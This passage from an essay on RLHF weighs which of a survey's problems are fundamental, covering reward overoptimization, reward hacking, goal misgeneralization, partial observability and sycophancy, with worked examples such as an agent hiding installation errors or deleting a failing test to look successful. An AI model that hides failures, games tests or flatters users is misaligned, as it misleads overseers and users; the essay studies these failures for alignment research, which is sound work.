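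Training a policy on a personalised reward model counts as RLHF under the survey's definition if the reward model learns from people's judgments. But training a separate chatbot for each of a million users would be expensive. A cheaper option is best-of-N sampling, in which a shared chatbot writes several answers and the user gets the one their reward model scores highest. This uses human feedback and a reward model but leaves the policy unchanged, so it's only partly RLHF.

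*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moves further away from RLHF. Its reward model takes one or a few samples of a person's writing and scores how closely a new text matches that person's style. The researchers trained it on about 17,200 pairs of texts, some written by real authors and others generated by a language model. The labels came from how they built each pair, not from people comparing the texts. The model gives a single-number reward for one person's taste, but it learns from that person's writing rather than their judgments.

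Personalisation also works best when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. One user can have formal replies and another casual ones. But if one user wants help tracking a former partner's location and the partner wants the chatbot to refuse, giving each their own reward model doesn't resolve the conflict. Under any alignment method, someone would have to decide whose preference counts.

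## Does the limit lie in finite training data?

Even if raters never made mistakes, all wanted the same thing, and a single number could capture it, the developer would still have only a limited number of their comparisons. Casper and colleagues list three fundamental problems that would remain. First, a reward model can misgeneralize, for example by rewarding confidence because correct answers in the training data tended to sound confident. Second, training against it can then lead to reward hacking. Third, a policy can fail in use even if all its training rewards were correct.

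Their main reason is that a finite sample can't perfectly represent an infinite range of cases. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers 100 pieces long, while the Anthropic project's 140,000 comparisons covered at most 280,000 answers.

Two points are enough to determine a straight line, even though the line contains infinitely many, as long as we know that it's straight. A reward model also relies on patterns that carry over to new cases, so it doesn't need to see every broken link to learn that broken links are bad. No such pattern will fit people's preferences exactly, so some error is bound to remain, as it does in every spam filter. But we can't tell from this how large the errors are, how fast they shrink with more data, or what happens when a developer trains a chatbot with a reward model that makes them.

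### What endless comparisons would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what a developer could learn from unlimited feedback of various kinds. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the result for comparisons. Lang, Foote and colleagues assume that raters see everything the system did and choose by the Boltzmann formula, and that the developer knows exactly how often raters would prefer any possible record of behaviour to any other. These probabilities determine the total reward of every record, up to one constant added to all of them.

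We can prove this by working backwards from probabilities to gaps in reward, because the formula gives each gap a different probability. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, A leads by one point. If they prefer B to C 88% of the time, B leads by two, so A leads C by three. We can set C at 0, which puts B at 2 and A at 3, or at 100, which puts B at 102 and A at 103. Either way A is best, and the best policy is the same.

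Raters comparing whole records may give the same answers whether an agent earned one point and then three, or three and then one, so how the total divides among the steps can remain unclear. This ambiguity doesn't affect the best policy either.

Casper and colleagues accurately cite the same research for the claim that many reward models can fit the feedback even with infinite data. But they omit Skalse and colleagues' further point that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome. With Boltzmann comparisons, and with most other kinds of feedback in the study, every such function has the same best policy in the environment where the developer collected the data. So, given ideal raters, a reward model misgeneralizes because it has too little data, and the infinite-data result gives little support for calling the limitation fundamental.

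One exception is raters who never make mistakes, because their choices reveal the order of the options but not how far apart they are in value. If they always prefer an option worth 11 points to one worth 5, and the one worth 5 to one worth nothing, we can't tell from their choices alone whether a coin flip between the best and worst options is better than a certain 5. A chatbot choosing among finished answers may not need to know this, but an agent whose actions have uncertain results does. Boltzmann raters confuse options more often when their values are close, so their mistakes reveal the distances. The result depends on their mistakes following that exact pattern, and Skalse and colleagues accept that real people are unlikely to fit it perfectly. The guarantee can also fail if raters see only part of what the system did.

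Another exception is a change of environment. Even unlimited comparisons collected on simulated computers without a payment system would not determine the reward for spending a customer's money. Learning from demonstrations is even more fragile. Suppose a command works half the time in training and a demonstrator treats it as worth one point on average. Success could be worth 2 and failure 0, or success could be worth −8 and failure 10. On a computer where the command always works, it would be worth 2 under the first explanation and −8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of data can leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one.

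### One bad answer in a thousand

Training data is finite, so consider a reward model that is almost always right. A chatbot's ordinary answers to a question have normally distributed quality, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores them all correctly. But one answer in 1,000 cites an invented medical trial. Its true quality is −5, but the reward model gives it 6, higher than an ordinary answer is ever likely to score.

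On the chatbot's original answers, this reward model ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, and its scores have a correlation of 0.94 with true quality. If raters had compared 100 pairs of answers to the question, there would be an 82% chance that none included the invented trial, so the error would be easy to miss.

Now the developer optimizes with best-of-n sampling. The chatbot writes *n* answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. The user therefore gets the bad answer whenever it is among the *n*, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$.

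| Answers written (*n*) | Chance that the user gets the bad answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 5% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 |
| 5,000 | 99% | −4.9 |

With the same reward model, choosing among 50 answers helps a lot, but choosing among 5,000 gives very bad results. The model's average error on the original answers is tiny, but the search keeps selecting the cases where it is wrong. A drift penalty $\beta$ only changes when this happens. Under the earlier formula for the ideal policy, the bad answer makes up about 2% of the chatbot's output at $\beta = 2$, 20% at $\beta = 1$ and 96% at $\beta = 0.5$.

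Fresh labels help because searching for high-reward answers makes the reward model's errors appear often enough for raters to catch them. If raters look at ten answers from the original chatbot, they have a 1% chance of seeing the invented trial. If they look at ten answers that were each selected as the best of 1,000, the chance is above 99.99%. They mark the answer down, and the developer refits the reward model. Suppose the next error affects one answer in 100,000. Best-of-1,000 will now return it only 1% of the time, so the developer can search much harder before needing another round of labels.

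A few labels in the right place can therefore do more than many collected in advance, provided that the raters can recognise an invented trial. But a reward model that has received fresh labels on one chatbot's mistakes may still be wrong about the mistakes another chatbot would make. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues reused learned reward models to train new agents from scratch, and found failures that researchers would miss if they tested only the agent trained alongside the reward model.

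### How hard a developer can push

Real reward models produce the same rise and fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. They used that model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimized a chatbot against the smaller models, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. With more optimization, the large model's score for the chatbot rose and then fell.

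They measured optimization by the KL divergence from the starting model, which for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, the gain in true score under best-of-n followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here $a$ reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and $b$ how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The peak comes at $d = a/(2b)$, so halving $b$ doubles both the distance a developer can go before the answers get worse and the gain at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the last $d$.

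Larger reward models and those trained on more data held up better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the final result substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it. A chatbot with five times as many parameters peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring, because in experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, reward hacking became more likely as agents became more capable. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two chatbot sizes, and they warn that their curves might not hold for systems able to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

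They also distinguish errors that only waste effort from errors that make answers worse. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Half of any apparent gain is then real. More optimization wastes more effort on noise, but it never makes the answers worse. If the true score falls, something else must be the cause, and they mainly suspect extrapolation. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. A reward model that is "never perfect" could have either kind of error, but only bad extrapolation makes further optimization harmful.

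Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, with GPT-4's judgments used as a proxy for true quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. These methods aren't RLHF by the survey's definition, so moving away from RLHF doesn't help in this case.

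Gao and colleagues couldn't find a neat rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the developer has $M$ comparisons, collected in advance. They prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

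where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to any given question. The reasoning resembles the best-of-n example. $M$ comparisons tell a developer about at most $2M$ answers, so the developer can do no better than pick the best relevant one. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

They tested the prediction by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and training much smaller proxy models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each, the peak gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this curve explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line. Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns.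 The pattern held when the researchers added realistic noise that changed a third of the labels.

If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling it means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power. A developer with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion, which would cost at least 130 billion dollars at Lambert's price of a dollar or more each. The safe amount of drift also grows slowly, since ten times as much data justifies at most about 2.3 extra units of KL divergence, or a best-of-n search through roughly ten times as many answers. So there is no fixed ceiling on what more data can achieve, but buying more soon becomes a poor way to improve a chatbot.

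This limit applies to comparisons chosen without knowing which answers are good. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. They also selected among existing answers instead of training a chatbot, and used no human raters.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, studied the benefit of collecting new comparisons as the model improves. The original model may rarely write the kind of answer the ideal policy would give, so comparing its answers reveals little about such answers. After one round of training, the model writes them more often, and the next comparisons are more informative. For a simplified chatbot with raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula, Kim and colleagues prove that a method limited to the original model's answers needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons that grows with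 $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted distance from the ideal policy. With fresh labels each round, the number grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000 and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 4.6.

The ideal policy in this proof includes a drift penalty, so the result doesn't justify optimizing without limit. Kim and colleagues also found that, on practical alignment tasks, methods using fresh answers beat the same methods on fixed data. But they caution that repeated training on one AI judge's signals can itself cause overfitting. Gao and colleagues had made a more modest estimate. By their curve, splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds a gain proportional to $\log k$, so going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to sixteen.

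### Hackable and hacked

Casper and colleagues claim only that reward hacking will always be possible with an imperfect reward model. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) make that claim precise in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, where they call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room equally. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But this proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time then earns half a point, while cleaning the kitchen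 every time earns nothing, although the owner prefers the clean kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, as chatbots can, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. Unlimited comparisons from ideal raters would produce a reward that ranks every policy correctly, but no finite number of comparisons can guarantee such a reward, so the survey is right that the possibility never goes away.

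The possibility may not matter much, though. A reward model that is never wrong by more than 0.01 points on any answer is almost certainly hackable, but the policy it scores highest can be at most 0.02 points worse than the truly best one, since the first policy's score can be at most 0.01 too high and the second's at most 0.01 too low. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a reward is hackable if it puts any pair of policies in the wrong order, even a pair that training would never encounter. Even so, they conclude that developers can't safely optimize learned rewards, and should test the resulting policy before using it.

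However, nobody can guarantee that a proxy will have a small error on *every* answer. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. The paper instead assumes something a developer can more plausibly achieve, that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy. In one of its simulations, a few self-driving cars help to manage traffic, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. After training on the proxy, the cars blocked a slip road. This raised the average speed by keeping the motorway fast, but left everyone on the slip road stuck. Human drivers almost never block slip roads, so the correlation didn't cover that behaviour.

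Their main theorem gives a condition under which staying close to the starting policy prevents this. If $r$ is the correlation, and we measure gains in standard deviations, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, is a measure of drift. Take the correlation of 0.94 from the invented-trial example. A proxy gain of 1.5 with a $\chi^2$ of 4 guarantees a true gain of about 0.9. With a proxy gain of 3 and a $\chi^2$ of 100, there is no guarantee of any gain, and the policy could be worse than the one it started from.

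The usual KL penalty is a weaker safeguard than a $\chi^2$ penalty because it grows much more slowly as answers get rarer. If a chatbot always gives an answer it used to give once in 1,000 times, the KL divergence is 6.9 and $\chi^2$ is 999. If it used to give that answer once in a million times, KL doubles to 13.8, while $\chi^2$ rises to nearly a million.

In their RLHF experiment, again with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward, the starting chatbot scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best $\chi^2$ penalty to 16.94. Both penalties prevented a collapse but improved only slightly on the starting score. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found a KL penalty no better than stopping early, though they suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings. *Goodhart's Law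 in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward, and gives bounds on the resulting loss.

For agents that take many steps, the developer has to penalise the right kind of drift from the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a system that gives insulin to diabetes patients, with a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of the drug. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the starting policy at every step, but its patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. In that simulation, penalising drift in the situations the agent reached worked much better than penalising drift in its actions. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

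These results make reward hacking look manageable within RLHF when the starting model is already good and needs only a modest change. They are much less reassuring when a developer wants behaviour that the starting model almost never produces, because a penalty on rare behaviour blocks the improvement as well as the hack.

### When every reward was right

Even with a perfect reward model, the policy could misgeneralize. Suppose a chatbot trains on questions in which users mention their own guess, and every guess happens to be right. A chatbot that works out the answer and one that agrees with the user would write the same replies and earn the same rewards. Training can't favour one rule over the other until a user guesses wrong. If one guess in 1,000 is wrong, there's a 37% chance that the first 1,000 questions contain no wrong guesses. Even with many more questions, agreeing with the user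 would lower the chatbot's reward on only 0.1% of them.

Casper and colleagues point to several studies of this kind of failure. In one, by Di Langosco and colleagues (2022), agents learned to play a video game in which they were rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. They could still avoid obstacles, so they had kept their skills but learned a different goal, one that had always led to the reward in training. This happened less often when the researchers placed the coin at random in more of the training levels.

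Casper and colleagues also mention a hypothetical case, from Shah and colleagues, in which a system trained with RLHF learns to pursue the means of getting rewards instead of the task. In training, the system gets good ratings by doing the task. If it later gained some influence over its own ratings, it could get good ones without doing the task.

The guarantee about endless comparisons doesn't cover these cases because it concerns the *best* policy. Training produces a policy that did well in the situations it encountered, and several rules may fit those situations equally well. More varied data rules some of them out, which is why Casper and colleagues consider the problem marginal. Their other reason for calling it fundamental, that real use always differs from training, is harder to answer than the one about finite samples, because even endless data collected this year would contain nothing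 from next year. A developer can keep training after release, but the new data will always lag slightly behind current use.

Neither reason has much to do with human feedback. The coin game involved no raters, and a chatbot trained on mathematics problems with a program checking every answer could also learn a rule that works only on problems like those. The survey's advice to avoid RLHF where a problem is fundamental therefore doesn't help here.

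A developer can look for cases in which plausible rules disagree, such as questions that include a wrong guess, and put plenty of them into training. This takes little effort once somebody has thought of the rival rule. If nobody has, the developer may discover that rule only when the chatbot fails in use.

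## Are some problems labelled tractable really fundamental?

Of the thirteen problems that Casper and colleagues' survey labels tractable, partial observability has the strongest case for being fundamental. Even unlimited comparisons can show what raters want only if the raters see everything the system did, and often they don't. Someone rating a chatbot's answer usually can't see the web pages it read, and someone rating a coding agent may see only a short summary of thousands of lines of logs. The survey labels the problem tractable because developers can show raters everything the policy observes.

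### What training learns from a partial view

Lang and colleagues assume that a rater looks at the screen, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges by the average value of the possibilities. If the same events always look the same on screen, they prove that standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns this apparent value:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

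Here $s$ is what happened and $O(s)$ is what the rater sees of it. $B$ is the probability the rater then gives to each possible history $s'$, and $G(s')$ is that history's true value.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The agent can skip the step, install the software normally, or install it with a command that discards any error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds 60% of the time, and a success is worth 10. A failure with a visible error is worth −10, and a hidden failure is worth −12 because nobody knows to repair it. Skipping is worth 0. A rater who finds no mention of CUDA in the log can't tell whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure.

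| Agent's choice | True average value | Apparent value, if the rater suspects a hidden failure 20% of the time | Apparent value, if the rater suspects it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | −2.4 | −10.8 |
| Install, errors shown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Install, errors hidden | 1.2 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

The trusting rater trains the agent to hide its errors. With these numbers, a rater stops doing so once their suspicion passes about 83%. Lang and colleagues ran simulations on their own version, and the agent's behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

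A suspicious rater can cause problems too. In Lang and colleagues' other main example, a successful installation of NumPy, a Python library, leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log that the rater would rather not read. A rater who distrusts silence pushes the agent to produce the log anyway. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step. They call the CUDA failure deceptive inflation, because the agent raises its rating by making the rater overestimate it more. They prove that when the best policy by RLHF's standard isn't truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

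### When a developer knows what raters believe

A developer who knew what the raters believed could try to correct for their mistakes. If raters gave a high score because they thought the agent had fixed a bug, the developer could credit the fix rather than what the agent actually did. Lang and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of the raters' beliefs isn't always enough to make this correction.

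Suppose that a coding agent either fixes a bug or deletes the test that exposed it. Either way, the rater sees a message that all tests passed. The rater thinks the two outcomes equally likely and rates the view 5. If $a$ is the value of the fix and $b$ the value of the deletion, the developer has learned that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b = 5$$

The ratings fit values of 10 for the fix and 0 for the deletion, but they also fit 0 for the fix and 10 for the deletion, or any pair of the form $5+t$ and $5-t$. The best agent fixes bugs under the first pair and deletes tests under the second. More ratings of the same view only repeat the 5. Any sensible person would reject the second pair, but they would have to use what they already know about bugs and tests, since the ratings fit both.

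The general theorem is that a set of values $\tilde{G}$ fits all the feedback exactly when

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The constant $c$ is harmless. $G'$ is a change in values that averages to zero, under the raters' beliefs, for every view they could see ($\ker \mathbf{B}$) and that some step-by-step reward could produce ($\operatorname{im} \Gamma$). In the example, it adds $t$ to the fix and subtracts $t$ from the deletion. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. In the CUDA case, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only an average of the two values. A reward that assigns a very high value to success with errors suppressed fits the feedback as well as the true one.

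The ambiguity vanishes in the NumPy case, because the raters' choices would miss only one change, and the developer can discard it since no sum of rewards over steps could produce it. The ambiguity also vanishes when the view is noisy but hides nothing permanently, provided the raters update their beliefs correctly and rule nothing out in advance. Suppose the screen adds a light that is green 80% of the time after a fix and 20% of the time after a deletion, and red otherwise. A rater who starts at even odds now gives the fix a probability of 80% on green and 20% on red, and so rates green 8 and red 2. Both ratings fit only if the fix is worth 10 and the deletion 0.

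In such cases, the developer needn't know the raters' beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. If the developer wrongly took the probabilities to be 90% and 10%, the inferred values would be 8.75 for the fix and 1.25 for the deletion, which is still the right order. Lang and colleagues also tested standard RLHF in four small simulated settings based on the CUDA and NumPy examples, and it failed to find the best policy in any of them. A version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck, because the theory had predicted remaining ambiguity.

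Nobody has a list of what a real rater believes about every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace the histories with features, such as whether the bug is gone and whether the tests are intact. Features recur, so if raters sometimes see a deleted test plainly and dislike it, the developer can apply that dislike to deletions the raters didn't see. The ambiguity disappears when the raters' beliefs, taken over all the views, cover every combination of features that can occur. But Lang and Forré concede that we can't model people's beliefs precisely and don't have an explicit list of the features people use. They suggest adapting a large AI model to supply an approximate list, and leave testing this to future work.

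### Does showing raters everything solve it?

The theorem assumes a partial view, whereas the survey's remedy is to remove it. The two therefore don't contradict each other, and Lang and colleagues hope to encourage researchers to ensure that raters see everything. For example, if a chatbot consulted three web pages, the developer can show raters the pages.

When an agent works for a day, a rater may not have the time to read a complete log of what it did. At ten seconds a line, a log of 10,000 lines takes almost 28 hours to read. Casper and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that limits on time or attention can amount to partial observability. Lang and Forré go further and treat failing to understand something as equivalent to not seeing it. Their example is an attempted proof, which a person can read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct. So when nobody can follow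 a complete log, partial observability, which Casper and colleagues' survey calls tractable, becomes a problem that it calls fundamental, the difficulty of judging hard tasks.

The developer could pay for a full investigation of a small sample. One percent of a dataset the size of the Anthropic project's would be 1,400 investigations. In the bug example, one careful look at each outcome is enough to tell 10 from 0, and a reward model that reads the whole log could then learn to make the same distinction. This would still be RLHF, and Lang and colleagues mention mixing expensive full evaluations with cheap partial ones. The approach works only if someone can find out what happened. They also suggest letting raters question the system about what it did, but getting an AI system to reliably report what it knows is an unsolved problem.

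Switching to a method without a reward model doesn't solve the problem. Lang and colleagues extend their argument to direct preference optimization, which learns from the same judgments of the same views. A check that doesn't depend on the rater's view, such as a program that tries to trigger the bug again, would help, but it is a different source of feedback. The problem therefore looks fundamental by the survey's definition whenever the work is too long or obscure for anyone to investigate. The tractable label is right for short answers with short sources.

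### Lapses of attention

The survey labels raters' simple mistakes tractable, and random slips do average out. But inattention may not be random. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposes that the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are

$$\ell = \eta + a\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought, $a$ is the attention that this particular pair gets, and $\eta$ is the pull of anything else, such as layout or the order of the answers.

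Suppose two answers about a medicine differ by 4 points because one has a decimal point in the wrong place, but raters barely look at the numbers, so $a$ is 0.05. The log-odds are 0.2, and 55% of raters pick the correct answer. If two good answers differ by only 0.2 points but get full attention, the log-odds are again 0.2 and the split is the same. A standard reward model therefore treats both pairs as near ties, even though the error in the first pair could poison somebody.

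Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, answer A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. With one choice of scale, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults happen to be obvious next to B. Most raters prefer the better answer in every pair. But the Bradley–Terry formula has to fit all three results with one score per answer, and the best fit gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. B ranks above A because it beats C so much more often than A does.

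Xing proves that comparisons alone, however many, can't separate value from attention and from the other pulls. The proof rests partly on letting $\eta$ take any value for any pair, which makes any data fit any values. If $\eta$ is zero, the majority on each pair still favours the better answer, and only the sizes of the gaps remain unknown. A developer who compared the reward model's ranking with the raw majorities would then catch the reversal of A and B. A real pull towards the wrong answer is worse, because the majority itself is then mistaken.

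The evidence that this matters in practice is mixed. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and looked for circular patterns of preference that no single score can represent. These patterns made up 4.2% of the variation, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average ($p = 0.008$). The effect was small, and it weakened or disappeared when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model. Pooling different people and questions can also produce such patterns, as Xing acknowledges.

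In Xing's other dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The choices gave a good deal of information about which bar was closer but almost none about how much closer. Response times gave some, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars tied and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A company that buys ratings could record response times at almost no cost. However, the tilt of a bar is in plain view, so the experiment doesn't test the case that should worry a developer most, where a response contains a hidden error such as a wrong decimal point.

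Xing says limited attention explains one of the fundamental limits of oversight, but the remedies that follow from the model are ordinary improvements to RLHF. The information each comparison gives about value scales with the square of the rater's attention, so raters who give a tenth as much attention have to make about a hundred times as many comparisons to establish which answer is better. It is therefore often better to pay raters to spend longer on fewer pairs. The problem can still be labelled tractable, but quality checks have to direct attention to the flaws raters miss, because adding raters won't do that.

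### Raters who like agreement

The survey also labels raters' harmful biases tractable. Its main example of the damage is sycophancy, though in 2023 Casper and colleagues thought it unclear how much of this RLHF caused. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), OpenAI attributed this to training that put too much weight on short-term preference signals.

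Shapira and colleagues work out when RLHF makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. For the ideal policy under a drift penalty $\beta$, agreement increases exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the agreeing replies than among the correcting ones. With a strong penalty, this means the agreeing replies must have the higher average reward, but with a weak one, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can be enough to increase agreement.

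Suppose a chatbot starts out agreeing with a user's mistake 30% of the time. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing replies, 90% score 0 and the other 10%, which are especially warm, score 3, so agreeing replies average 0.3. Training with $\beta = 2$ cuts agreement to 26%, but training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises it to 71%, and nearly all of those agreeing replies are the warm kind.

To test how often real reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the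 others. So RLHF pushed towards the truth on most of these questions, although a model that had gone through full RLHF was still more sycophantic overall than before.

Raters can make a reward model sycophantic without favouring either side of a dispute. If they prefer replies that side with whoever is asking, the model can learn to agree with people who hold opposite views, so even a panel with perfectly balanced opinions could produce this bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also judges the replies, as the workers in the Anthropic project did, because that person may believe a mistake in the question. Having someone else judge the replies would be a simple change, but they did not test it.

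They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, a penalty of 0.86 brings agreement back to 30%. They prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the right penalty gives the one closest to the policy ordinary RLHF would produce. Training with the penalty is still RLHF, and they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a penalty of this type reduced sycophancy.

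They didn't train a model with their version, though, and it has two weak points. It needs a detector for agreement, and they warn that a model trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes, for example by endorsing a view through selective framing. It also requires the developer to know which beliefs are false. The developer can check a sum or a date, but if the raters and the developer share a false belief, nobody would apply the penalty. The label "tractable" seems right for sycophancy about checkable facts. For other sycophancy, the difficulty is much the same as one the survey labels fundamental elsewhere, that a model can win approval by exploiting people's weaknesses.

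### Attackers and lost variety

Casper and colleagues classed adversarial attacks as a tractable problem but marked it as a close call. Training on attacks as well as ordinary questions helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will resist them. A model can be vulnerable even with a perfect reward and superhuman skill. Their survey cites work in which Wang and colleagues built opponents that beat professional-level Go programs, which had learned from wins and losses rather than human approval.

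Wolf and colleagues, whom the survey cites, make a theoretical argument that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can bring it back, and a longer prompt can do so more reliably. Their setting is idealised, but their conclusion matches experience with chatbots. Developers block known jailbreaks, people find others, and companies add filters and monitoring because training alone doesn't stop them.

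The survey labels misgeneralization fundamental because a finite sample can't cover every case. That reason applies even more strongly to attacks, because an attacker deliberately picks the cases the sample missed. If misgeneralization is fundamental for that reason, adversarial exploitability should be too. Replacing RLHF with another method wouldn't solve either problem, so that test gives no grounds for labelling them differently.

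Mode collapse is different, because here the proposed remedy aims at the cause. Suppose a chatbot makes 70% of its fictional doctors men, and the developer wants half. If $p^*$ is the distribution that the developer wants and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, then by the earlier formula the reward

$$r = \beta \log \frac{p^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

makes the ideal policy equal to $p^*$. In the example, men get a reward of about $-0.34\beta$ and women about $+0.51\beta$, and the chatbot ends up at half and half. A developer can combine such a term with a reward model learned from people, so the method remains RLHF.

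Somebody has to choose the target distribution $p^*$, which is easy for fictional doctors but contentious for political opinions, where the survey cites evidence that RLHF narrows the range that models express. The survey also cites OpenAI's finding that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were right. There the target is at least clear, since answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The difficulty lies in choosing the target, and training towards it is then ordinary engineering, so the problem should keep the label "tractable".

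### Harms that no rating contains

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, object to the labels on other grounds. They point out that the challenges listed in the survey, both tractable and fundamental, concern only the technical side of training a model and leave out how people interact with it afterwards. They repeat the point in the journal version, *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025). In the preprint, they call feedback training "woefully insufficient" for safe and ethical AI. In the journal version, they call it "deeply insufficient" and add that treating RLHF as a silver bullet may be counterproductive.

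They argue that many harms arise from the setting in which people use a system, while raters judge examples without that setting. Suppose someone asks for a cheerful review of a toaster. A rater sees a well-written paragraph and approves. But if ten thousand people make the same request for toasters they have never owned, shoppers can no longer rely on reviews. A rater can't see that harm in any single comparison. The survey's remedy for partial observability, showing the rater everything the policy observes, wouldn't reveal it either, because the policy also sees only one request at a time.

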